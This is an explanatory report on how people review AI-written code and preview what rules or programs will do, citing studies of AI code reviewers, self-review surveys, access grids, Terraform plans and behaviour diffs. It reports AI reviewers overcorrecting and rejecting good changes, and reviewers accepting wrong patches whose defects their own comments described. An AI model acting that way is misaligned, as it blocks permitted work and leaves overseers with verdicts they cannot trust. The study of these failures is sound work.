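An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it, approves or rejects it, or rewrites it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI of CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and on ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, judges preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

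In a second study from 2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs, sometimes with an automatically generated review as a starting point. The experts agreed with most of the issues it raised, and they tended to look at the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. With the automated review, they reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they did not save time. Both studies used models that are now old, but the effect on attention probably depends less on the model, since any list of comments draws a reader to the places it mentions.

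Current AI reviewers also raise a narrower range of concerns than people do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge about the project.

Anyone choosing an AI reviewer needs to know both how many defects it misses and how much good code it rejects, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports both figures for several models. Its developers planted 65 defects in copies of their scientific software and prepared 69 changes without planted defects. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the other 47 went to an AI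 reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of those 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes without planted defects. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most good changes.

Some of those rejections were more reasonable than they sound, since most of the objections pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Reviewers can also demand more than the requirement specifies. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) calls this overcorrection. A team that receives too many such objections may start to ignore them all.

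### Ninety patches that passed their tests

Planted defects may be easier to find than the ones that models make themselves. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used real defects in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They collected 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports. They then used stricter tests and their own checks to class 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct. A second reader is supposed to catch wrong patches like these, which ordinary tests miss.

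Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family each reviewed every patch at three "effort" settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the bug report and the rest of the program, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
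|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Every reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst accepted 78%. More effort helped all three models, but Opus barely improved from medium to high effort. A few reviews by Sonnet and Haiku gave no usable verdict and appear in the table as rejections.

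Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches that have passed their tests, and 167 of them are wrong, which is about the share that the stricter tests find among Django patches. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the wrong patches and accept the other 76. It would also reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83.3% to 91.2%, but about one accepted patch in 11 would still be wrong.

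The reviewers may have done better than this, because some patches counted as wrong may not be wrong. The stricter tests come from the official fix for each bug and may check details that are not in the bug report. A model compared each report with the test that the patch had failed, and judged that the report required the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 cases. It judged that the report did not require the behaviour in 32 cases and that the answer was unclear in 14. The remaining three patches had not failed a test. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the six patches that failed to do what the report required. Six patches are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that part of the problem is deciding what behaviour the report requires, which a written specification might have made clear.

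The AI reviewers also noticed defects in some of the patches they accepted. Across all the settings, they accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may have decided that it did not matter or that the report did not cover it. A person who checks only the verdict would miss these comments. Reading the comments on accepted changes takes little time and could catch some serious defects before deployment.

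Remembering the official fix did not help Opus either. It had probably seen many of the fixes in training, since it could reproduce 67% of their new lines from the bug report alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the official fix completely and 31% when it could recall only part of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may compare the patch with a fix it remembers instead of with the report. But the bugs whose fixes it remembered may also have been harder to judge. The figures may be different for new private code, because no model can remember a fix for it.

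Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, did the statistics, drafted the paper and judged what each bug report required. No person checked those judgements. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system for running coding agents that puts every change through an AI review, and Zhang is a member of the same project. However, the researchers registered their plan for the Opus part before running it and published most of their data. They also concluded that no setting is a strong safeguard, which does little to promote AI review.

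### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

A reviewer's score on a general test can overstate how much it will help with a particular author's code. Suppose a model writes code with 100 bugs, and the AI reviewer usually catches 80% of bugs. If the reviewer catches this model's bugs at that rate, 20 will remain, but more will remain if it catches a smaller share of them.

Now suppose half of the bugs come from misunderstandings that both models share. For example, both might misread Lahiri's request about duplicates the same way. The reviewer still catches 80% of the ordinary bugs but only 10% of the shared ones, because that code is consistent with the shared misunderstanding.

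| | Independent mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs caught | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Shared bugs caught | (none to catch) | 5 of 50 |
| Bugs remaining | 20 | 55 |

The reviewer is equally good at finding ordinary bugs in both cases, but in the second it misses almost three times as many bugs overall. The percentages are invented. How much real models share depends on the models and the work.

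*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models reviewing their own code with models reviewing each other's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running any code, and returned each solution either unchanged or corrected.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
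|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Opus fixed 26 of the same 33. Perhaps it did better because it makes different mistakes, but it was also the stronger programmer. On Opus's ten failures, the two reviewers did equally well, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 solutions that had been correct. Choosing a reviewer from another company is therefore not enough. A weaker reviewer that can rewrite code may do more harm than good, and a team could avoid this by letting it comment but not edit.

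Models from different companies can also miss the same bug because none of them has the information needed to find it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports some very small tests of this. Claude found all five ordinary bugs planted in five short functions. Five more functions broke conventions of a particular trade, such as how to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. Detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how apparent the mistake was from the code alone. One of these functions used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values, and all five AI reviews called the calculation correct while raising a different concern. Detection rates for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%. One sentence in the specification can supply a missing convention, which adding a second model cannot do.

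Reviewers from the same model family also accept many of the same wrong patches. In the study of Django patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 patches (26 × 28 ÷ 55), but both accepted 21. Rejecting every patch that either reviewer rejected would therefore have stopped 34 wrong patches instead of the expected 42 or so. Some of that overlap may reflect patches that were not clearly wrong. Running the same reviewer again may add even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20.

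In many companies, AI agents already review their own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies worry about reviewing. Wu and colleagues found that only 12% of developers rely on another AI tool when reviewing, but they asked about developers' own habits, not their organisations' practices.

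Public code gives a similar impression. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 7,625 were reviewed only by AI agents. People took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests, although some maintainers may have read a change without commenting.

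Human review may since have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had prompted the agent examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. That developer may share the agent's misunderstanding, especially if it began with the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues warn that independent review can look more or less common for agent-written code than for human-written code, depending on whether this developer counts as a reviewer.

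In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI review tool flags. This can catch false reports, but to find bugs the tool missed, someone has to read the code it passed. Since the experts in Tufano and colleagues' experiment tended to look only where the automated review pointed, it is probably better to read the riskiest parts of a change before opening the AI's comments.

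## Previewing what a rule or program will do

Someone who reads code or rules has to work out the behaviour from the text. A preview displays the behaviour itself, so the reviewer can compare it directly with the written requirement. Different artefacts need different kinds of preview:

| Preview | What the reviewer sees | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered page | The website that the code produces | Does the order button work? |
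| Step-by-step run | Each action of a script, shown on the page where it happens | Is the script copying the right phone number? |
| Table of effective permissions | What each person can do to each file after all the rules take effect | Can Jana edit this file? |
| List of pending changes | What the software would create, change or delete | Will this update delete the database? |
| Behaviour diff | The situations in which two versions act differently | Does the new version lock the door at any new times? |

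### Websites and scripts

The simplest way to preview a website is to open it and try it. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform where people build websites with an AI agent. After the agent edits the code, the user can read the changed lines in a diff and try the new site in a preview tab before accepting or rejecting the edits. Thirteen computer science students used the platform to make 22 game websites, sending the agent about 13 prompts per game. Their games scored higher for enjoyment, creativity and style than games the agent made alone, even when the agent followed seven of its own suggestions for improvement.

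Two of the researchers did the scoring, and they often disagreed. The students could also write prompts, edit the code and read diffs, so it is unclear how much the preview contributed. Balepur and colleagues did not test whether the preview helped anyone find mistakes. A rendered page also shows only what appears on screen, so a sign-up form may look right and accept a test user while storing passwords without protection.

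A web automation script clicks, types and copies on websites in place of a person. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MIWA*, built several previews into a tool for making such scripts. The user demonstrates a few steps, such as copying the phone numbers of the first two shops in a list, and the tool writes a script that continues the pattern. It uses a search algorithm and no language model. The user can then check the script in four ways:

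- **Description:** The tool lists the script's steps in English, with fixed wording for each kind of instruction.
- **Highlighting:** When the user points at a name in the description, such as PHONE, every matching item on the website lights up.
- **Single steps:** The user can run the script one item at a time.
- **Warnings:** The tool raises an alert if an item is missing, empty, the same as the last one or in a different format from the rest of its column.

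Different checks reveal different mistakes. In an invented example, a researcher collects the details of nearby Subway restaurants and accidentally copies the distance, 0.2 miles, as part of an address. A format warning reveals the error. Her first script also covers only the first page of results. Its description has no step for clicking "next page", but she notices the omission only when the script stops. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study also noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones, so a reviewer should ask what a description leaves out.

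Chen and colleagues tested the tool with 24 computer science students, 14 of whom had written web automation scripts before. Each student did one task with MIWA and another with Rousillon, an earlier tool that displays scripts as visual blocks.

| | MIWA | Rousillon |
|---|---|---|
| Students who produced a correct script within 20 minutes | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Students whose first attempt failed | 8 | 15 |
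| Average time | 3 min 58 s | 8 min 44 s |
| Average confidence in the script, from 1 to 7 | 6.50 | 5.58 |

Nearly everyone succeeded with both tools, so the main difference was speed. The students rated the highlighting as the most useful feature, but MIWA also let them correct one demonstrated step without starting again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the features' effects. Since every MIWA user finished with a correct script, the study also cannot show whether previews make people too confident in a wrong one.

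A preview can mislead if it does not come from the version under review. Krosnick and Oney's *Toward Providing Live Feedback in Web Automation IDEs* describes VizMac, a tool that records a person's actions on a website, turns them into code and replays the recording as an animation. When a programmer clicks on a line of the code, the animation shows the page before and after that action. The tool sometimes failed to turn a recorded click into code, but the animation still showed the click. The animation also kept showing the original recording after the programmer edited the code. One of the eight programmers who tried VizMac suggested that it should update with each edit.

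Four of the eight programmers used the visual features, partly to work out which lines to change. Krosnick and Oney did not report an accuracy score, so the study offers design ideas but no evidence that VizMac reduces mistakes. Participants usually tested with a single set of inputs until their script worked, which can miss errors. Some of their flight-search scripts worked for dates in the current or next month but failed for later dates, because the script had to move the calendar forward first.

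### Who can open which file

A reviewer cannot watch an access policy run in the same way, because its effects are spread across every user and resource. Most tools display the policy as a list of rules, which can hide who has access. In an example from CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, a user called wesley can write to a file because he belongs to a group that has permission. The Windows XP screen for wesley appears to show that he can only read the file, because the group's rules appear separately. Many people in user studies misread this policy.

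*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) tested a display that shows the combined result of all the rules. Files and folders run down the side, and users and groups run across the top. Each cell contains four small squares, one each for permission to read, write, execute and delete. Green means allowed, red means denied, and yellow means permission varies within a group or folder. The reviewer can expand the grid to see the details.

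The test compared the grid with the Windows XP screen and had 36 participants. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) gives accuracy figures for nine types of task, each with a small and a large policy. Accuracy with the grid was higher in 13 of these 18 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The simple averages are 84% for the grid and 57% for Windows. In three comparisons, accuracy was 0%, 0% and 6% with Windows, and 61%, 89% and 100% with the grid. Many tasks involved changing a policy, so these figures partly measure how easy it was to edit.

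The researchers had also changed how the system settles conflicts between rules. In the grid version the most recent rule took precedence, unlike in Windows, so some of the improvement may have come from the new method instead of the display. Their second study, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009), tested this with 54 novices in three groups. One group used the Windows screen, another the grid with the Windows method, and the third the grid with a method that favours the more specific rule. The method made a large difference even when the display stayed the same, although neither method was better for every task.

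Jana, a user, needs access to a file that one of her groups may open and another may not. Under the Windows method, the denial overrides the permission. Many participants added a rule that allowed Jana herself to open the file, and assumed they had finished. She still had no access, but the Windows screen displayed their new rule, and her actual permissions were three clicks away. The grid shows at once that her squares are red. But under the Windows method they stay red when the administrator clicks on them, because the group's denial still applies. The administrator has to remove that denial, which affects everyone in the group, or take Jana out of the group, which may affect her access to other files.

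A grid works best when every answer is yes or no. In the shop's refund policy, the answer for "refund-agent" depends on the size of the refund, so the cell would need to show the $500 limit. Otherwise, a reviewer might take a green square to mean that any refund is allowed.

A preview helps only if reviewers look at it. The thesis *Proximity Displays for Access Control* notes that ordinary users treat access control as a secondary task and rarely open a separate page to check it. It proposes putting a small display beside each file or photo to show who currently has access. Administrators whose job is to approve policies may be more diligent, but households and small businesses would probably benefit from seeing permissions where people already work.

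### Dry runs for cloud infrastructure

Many companies describe their servers, databases and networks in text files, and a tool then creates whatever the files describe. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one such tool. Before changing anything, it can produce a plan, which is a form of dry run. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps:

1. Read the current state of the resources that already exist.
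2. Compare that state with the files.
3. List the actions that would make the resources match the files.

A Terraform plan shows the reviewer what Terraform would create, update and destroy. It can reveal that a small edit has a large effect, because Terraform can change some settings only by replacing the whole resource. Mintlify's *execution plans*, a guide to how Terraform plans changes, gives the example of a server's availability zone, the part of a cloud region where it runs. A text diff would show a one-line edit, but the plan would show that Terraform would destroy the server and create another. The reviewer could then ask what data the old server holds.

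Some details are unknown until the change happens. For instance, the cloud provider chooses a new server's public address when it creates the server, so the plan cannot include it. In sample output from Mintlify, such values appear as "(known after apply)". If an address or identifier matters for security, the reviewer has to check it after the change.

Developers often attach a plan to a proposed change for colleagues to review, but the plan can go out of date if somebody alters the same servers before the team applies the change. HashiCorp therefore advises teams to check the final plan again before applying it. Teams can also save a plan to a file and have Terraform carry it out. The file may contain passwords or other secrets in readable form, so they should be careful about who they send it to.

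The options used to create a plan also affect what it shows. One option skips the check for outside changes, which makes planning faster but can make the plan incomplete or wrong. Another limits the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies. A reviewer who receives a surprisingly short plan should ask whether anyone used these options.

Even a complete plan lists changes to resources, not their consequences. It can show that Terraform will add a firewall rule, but the reviewer still has to work out who could then get through the firewall.

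### Finding every difference between two programs

Running two versions side by side is not enough for a full behaviour diff, because they may agree in every situation the reviewer happens to try. Zhao and colleagues solve this for trigger-action rules by building a map of the house, known as a transition system, for each version. Software does this as follows:

1. List every state the house could be in, which for Alice's door means eight.
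2. Draw an arrow for each event that could happen in each state. Here there are three: Alice wakes or falls asleep, day turns to night or back, and somebody locks or unlocks the door.
3. Redirect the arrows according to the rules.
4. Start from a chosen state and follow the arrows to find every state the house can reach.
5. Take the states that the house can reach under both programs, and compare what each event leads to.

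Suppose Alice is asleep during the day and the door is locked. Without any rules, an attempt to unlock the door would lead to the state "asleep, day, unlocked". Program A has no rule for this case, so its arrow still points to that state. Rule 3 of Program B locks the door whenever it unlocks while Alice is asleep, so the software points that arrow back to the starting state, "asleep, day, locked".

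If Alice starts out awake during the day with the door locked, the programs allow these states:

| Alice | Time | Door | Reachable under A | Reachable under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Day | Locked | Yes | Yes |
| Awake | Day | Unlocked | Yes | Yes |
| Awake | Night | Locked | Yes | Yes |
| Awake | Night | Unlocked | Yes | No |
| Asleep | Day | Locked | Yes | Yes |
| Asleep | Day | Unlocked | Yes | No |
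| Asleep | Night | Locked | Yes | Yes |
| Asleep | Night | Unlocked | No | No |

Five states are reachable under both programs. Three events can happen in each, so the software compares 15 situations. The programs produce the same outcome in 13 of them and different outcomes in two: an attempt to unlock the door while Alice is awake at night, and an attempt while she is asleep during the day. This matches the earlier comparison by hand. The software merges situations that differ only in a detail that does not affect the outcome, and leaves that detail out.

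The software also uses this map to report what is always or never true. Under Program A, only one state is unreachable, so the software reports that the door will always be locked when Alice is asleep and it is night. Program B has three unreachable states. In two of them, Alice is asleep and the door is unlocked, once by day and once by night. Since the time makes no difference, the software drops it and reports that the door will always be locked when Alice is asleep. It combines the two night-time states in the same way and reports that the door will always be locked at night. If all four states with an unlocked door were unreachable, the software would drop both conditions and report that the door will always be locked.

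The software also looks for events that the rules always block, such as the door unlocking while Alice is asleep. It omits an event if a statement about states already covers it, as one does here. It then separates the statements that hold under both programs from those that hold under only one. Program B keeps Program A's guarantee and adds two stronger ones.

Statements like these can expose a missing rule. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Differences to Improve End-User Understanding of Trigger-Action Programs*, give an example in which a user wants the lights never to be on during the day while the curtains are open. One program has three rules that turn the lights off, triggered when the curtains open, the lights come on or day breaks. A second program lacks the daybreak rule. A text diff shows only a missing line, while a comparison of properties shows that the second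 program doesn't guarantee what the user wanted. The paper's early prototype also marks the rules behind each statement, because people in pilot tests wanted to see them.

A map of a whole house could have too many states to analyse, so Zhao and colleagues include only the devices and conditions that appear in the rules. They record a measurement such as temperature only as above or below a rule's threshold. Their largest example had seven yes-or-no conditions, giving 128 states. An ordinary laptop took eight seconds to find 19 situations in which two programs differed, and five seconds to compare their properties.

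### Five displays, 107 people

To find out whether this helps, Zhao and colleagues recruited 107 people online and randomly assigned each to one of five displays:

- **Plain rules:** The rules of one program at a time.
- **Text diff:** Two programs side by side, with the differing text highlighted.
- **Flowcharts:** Every situation in which two programs have different outcomes, with both outcomes shown.
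- **Questions:** The same kind of situation as a multiple-choice question about what should happen. The display then gives the percentage of situations in which each program matches the person's answers.
- **Properties:** The "always" and "never" statements that hold under each program.

Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. The researchers, not an AI system, wrote the programs. Tasks 3, 4 and 6 used long programs with many rules acting on the same devices. The table lists the displays whose users were significantly more likely to answer correctly.

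| Task | Better than plain rules | Better than text diff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does an edited program keep the original behaviour and also turn off the tap when Alice leaves the bathroom? | None; properties did worse | None |
| 2. Which edited programs, if any, turn off the air conditioning when nobody is home and otherwise leave it alone? | None | None |
| 3. Does an edited program still keep the camera on whenever the door is unlocked or Alice is asleep? | Flowcharts, questions, properties | Flowcharts, questions |
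| 4. Which edited programs, if any, still keep exactly one of three windows open? | Flowcharts, questions | Flowcharts |
| 5. Which of 27 programs, if any, give Alice fresh air without interrupting her television? | None | None |
| 6. Which edited programs, if any, allow only one of several devices to be on at a time? | Questions, properties | Questions, properties |

Plain rules were good enough for short programs, and behaviour diffs helped with long ones. Across all six tasks, people with flowcharts or questions gave significantly more correct answers than people with any of the other three displays. But the average over everyone was only 2.9 correct answers out of six. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult tasks that would bring out the strengths of each display, so scores on a household's own rules could be quite different.

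Flowcharts worked less well when there was a lot to compare. They show two programs at a time, and one task involved 27 programs, which make 351 possible pairs. On that task, people who answered questions did significantly better than people with flowcharts, but not significantly better than people with plain rules or a text diff. On task 6, where two programs could differ in 19 situations, flowcharts gave no significant advantage over either text-based display.

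The questions display did well on task 6, even though a fault in the experiment meant people saw only seven of its 21 questions. Seven may have been enough because the goal treated every device the same way. It would not be safe to assume seven are enough for a front door, because the one dangerous situation could be among the missing questions.

The properties display had a different problem in task 1, where neither program had any "always" or "never" statements to show. The screen explained this, but some participants thought the display was broken, and a few concluded that the two programs were the same. An empty preview therefore needs to make clear whether the tool found no differences or could not check for them. Zhao and colleagues recommend displaying the rules beside the properties, which would give people something to check when there are no properties to show.

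The time people took did not differ significantly between displays, so the better answers did not come from working longer. Mean scores on a standard usability scale, where 68 is about average, ranged from 53.8 to 69.9, and these differences were not significant either. People who answered questions found the tasks less demanding than people with plain rules did.

Confidence did not differ significantly between displays, overall or on any single task. People with plain rules did much worse on the long programs but were not noticeably less sure of their answers. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they need a better preview. Program length and complexity are better guides, and Zhao and colleagues suggest switching from plain rules to a behaviour diff as programs grow. They favour questions as the default because these helped with a wider range of tasks.

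Questions may also help people discover what they want. If Alice compared Programs A and B this way, she would see a question about what should happen when she is awake at night and the door unlocks. She might then think of a guest and realise that she does not want the door locked all night after all.

She would not get that question if she compared Programs B and C. A behaviour diff leaves out every situation where the versions agree, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share. A first draft from an AI system has no earlier version to compare with, but a reviewer could compare it with a program that has no rules. For Program B, this would produce five situations before any merging. In three, the door stays locked when somebody tries to unlock it, and in the other two it locks by itself, when Alice falls asleep or when night falls.

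## Choosing which examples a preview shows

Software can compare every situation for one front door, but most previews show only a few examples. A reviewer cannot distinguish between rules that give the same results on those examples. Suppose a preview shows Alice that the door unlocks when she is awake during the day and stays locked when she is asleep at night. Programs A, B and C all do this, so she cannot tell from the preview which one she has.

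The version space is the set of rules that still fit everything the reviewer has seen. A good preview needs distinguishing inputs, which are cases where two of those rules give different results. For Programs A and B, one such case is an attempt to unlock the door while Alice is awake at night.

### Six rules for one desk

In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) analyzed what a preview leaves undetermined in an editor for an AI assistant's memory. In their example, someone buys a desk to fit a temporary workspace. The assistant remembers the purchase, and the buyer sets a rule for how it may use that memory. The rule has two settings. One controls whether the assistant may state the fact when asked. The other lets the fact influence recommendations for no task, only the original task, or any task, so there are six possible rules.

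A buyer wants an assistant to remember a desk but use that information only when recommending things for the workspace. To confirm the rule, the editor shows an allowed use, recommending a matching shelf, and a blocked one, claiming that the buyer generally prefers pale wood. But none of the editor's six rules allows claims about someone's general tastes, so the blocked example doesn't eliminate any of them. Four of the six fit both examples, and two of those four would also let the desk influence recommendations for a new home.

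Only three questions separate the rules:

| May state the purchase? | May use it for the workspace? | May use it for a new home? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No (the intended rule) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

Tonni and Shahid considered 16 possible requests, which varied in the person, the task and the purpose. The intended rule allows three and blocks 13, so the editor could show 39 different pairs of one allowed and one blocked example. The only blocked request that any other rule would allow is the recommendation for a new home, which appears in three pairs. In the other 36, the blocked example eliminates none of the rules. On average, a pair is consistent with 3.2 of the six rules, and no pair is consistent with only the intended one.

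Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible patterns, too few to tell six rules apart. Three answers have eight, and the three questions in the table give each rule a different pattern. Some rules need fewer examples. Two answers are enough to identify the third rule, because it is the only one that lets the assistant both state the purchase and use it for a new home. The intended rule needs all three, because the buyer has to see that it covers the workspace and nothing beyond it.

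If the buyer has stated a preference, such as for pale wood, another setting in the editor controls whether the assistant may treat that preference as lasting. With this setting there are 12 rules, and four questions can tell them apart.

### When one permission depends on another

The count grows faster when permissions depend on each other. In a larger version of the editor, the assistant may recommend something, pass the fact to a named person or follow up on the task only if it may also state the fact. Permissions can also expire after a week. This gives 25 possible rules for a one-off choice. Tonni and Shahid found that a fixed list needs six questions to tell these rules apart, even though five answers can form 32 patterns.

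The list has to include the question of whether the assistant may state the fact today, because a rule might allow that and nothing else. For most rules the question is redundant, since permission to do anything else already implies the answer, but nobody knows in advance which rule the buyer has.

Software that chooses each question after seeing the last answer never needs more than five. It could ask in this order:

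1. May the assistant state the fact a week from now?
2. May it pass the fact to the named person today?
3. May it follow up on the task today?
4. May it use the fact today in a recommendation for the same task?
5. If the fourth answer is yes, may it do so for another task? If the fourth answer is no and so are all the others, may it state the fact today?

With explicit preferences, the larger editor has 77 rules. A fixed list then needs nine questions, and adaptive questioning needs at most seven.

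### The question the buyer cares about

Choosing the test that splits the remaining rules most evenly removes about half of them whatever the answer. But this method treats every difference between rules as equally important, while the desk's buyer cares most about what will happen in the new home.

Tonni and Shahid compared several ways of choosing two tests. The table shows how many rules remain if the buyer's rule limits recommendations to the original task.

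| How the two tests are chosen | One-off choice: rules left of 6 | Explicit preference: rules left of 12 | Do they settle the new-home question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor's original preview | 4 | 6 | No |
| At random from all 16 requests | 4.8 on average | 9.0 on average | Only by luck |
| At random from requests that separate rules | 2.0 on average | 3.8 on average | Only by luck |
| Most even split each time | 2 | 3 | Depends on a tie for the one-off choice; no for the explicit preference |
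| One allowed use, then the new home | 2 | 4 | Yes |

For an explicit preference, two questions split the possible rules most evenly: whether the assistant may state the fact, and whether it may treat the preference as lasting. Asking both leaves three rules, one for each recommendation setting, so the buyer still doesn't know whether the assistant would use the memory for the new home. Asking about the new home leaves four rules, but the assistant wouldn't use the memory there under any of them, so this preview is more useful to this buyer.

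Once the editor drops requests that every rule answers the same way, two tests picked at random do nearly as well as tests chosen to split the rules evenly. A toolmaker who can't build an adaptive system could at least remove those requests.

### Twenty people and the rule they had just chosen

In a pilot, Tonni and Shahid asked 20 adults to choose a recommendation setting for the desk. Each then saw a preview whose blocked example was one that every rule blocks, and predicted whether their rule would permit two uses, a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten of the 20 were wrong or unsure about at least one. Five were wrong about the lamp, while three were wrong and three unsure about the bookcase. Four people expected their rule to allow a use it blocks, and four expected it to block a use it allows, so people were not simply too trusting or too cautious.

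After seeing the outcomes, none of those ten people said that they matched what they wanted. Nine of the other ten did.

The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, and half of them finished the survey in 41 seconds or less, so rushing may explain some of the mistakes. Because everyone saw the same kind of weak preview, the pilot cannot show that the preview caused the errors or that a better one would prevent them. It does show that people can choose a setting without knowing what it does.

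The phrase "only this task" may cause some of the trouble, since a person could reasonably see a bookcase for a new apartment as part of the same furnishing project. Software also has difficulty telling whether two requests belong to the same task. In a test on 24 invented pairs of requests, half of which continued the same task, comparing the tasks' names recognised only three of the 12 that did. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, recognised 11 and made no false matches, although AI tools had helped to write the answer key. The prototype instead asks the person to confirm the task. The drawback is that it blocked all 12 saved requests in which the same task had a new name.

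### Asking where two programs disagree

Researchers met the same problem earlier in programming by example, where a person supplies a few inputs with the right outputs and a tool searches for a program that fits. Many programs usually fit. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, used distinguishing inputs to choose among them. *Sciduction* (2012) describes the method, which runs roughly like this:

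1. Find a program that fits every example so far.
2. Search for a second program that also fits but behaves differently, along with an input on which the two disagree.
3. Get the right output for that input and add it to the examples.
4. Repeat until there is no second program.

Jha and colleagues demonstrated the method on small programs that manipulate bits and on deliberately obscured code, such as malware. Running the obscured code can supply the right outputs, so no person has to provide them. *Sciduction* reports that the method needed only a few rounds in practice. The teaching dimension of a set of programs is the smallest number of examples that is enough to single out any program in the set, and it was evidently small for these problems.

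When a person answers, the last remaining program can still be wrong, either because the tool's search set never included the intended program or because a mistaken answer eliminated it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) assumes that every answer is correct and includes a final check of the surviving program against its specification. A reviewer who reaches a single rule should likewise check it against the written requirement.

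### What happened when people answered the questions

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) presents FlashProg, a tool that turns text files into tables. The user highlights a few items, and the tool finds programs that would extract the rest. As many as 10^30 programs can fit a few examples. If all of them behaved differently, finding the right one would take about 100 yes-or-no questions, even if each answer ruled out half of the remaining programs.

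FlashProg avoids this by comparing its most likely program with ten close alternatives only on the user's own file. When two programs extract different text, it asks the user which is right. For a list of authors, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither. In the user study, people never needed more than five rounds for one type of item. However, the answers only settle what the program should extract from that file, and it could still fail on the next one.

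The study had 29 participants, most of them experienced programmers. Each extracted data from three files, and the researchers varied which help was available:

- **Basic:** Highlighted text and a table of results.
- **Program viewer:** The basic version, plus the program in English with alternatives for each part.
- **Questions:** The basic version, plus questions about text on which programs disagreed.

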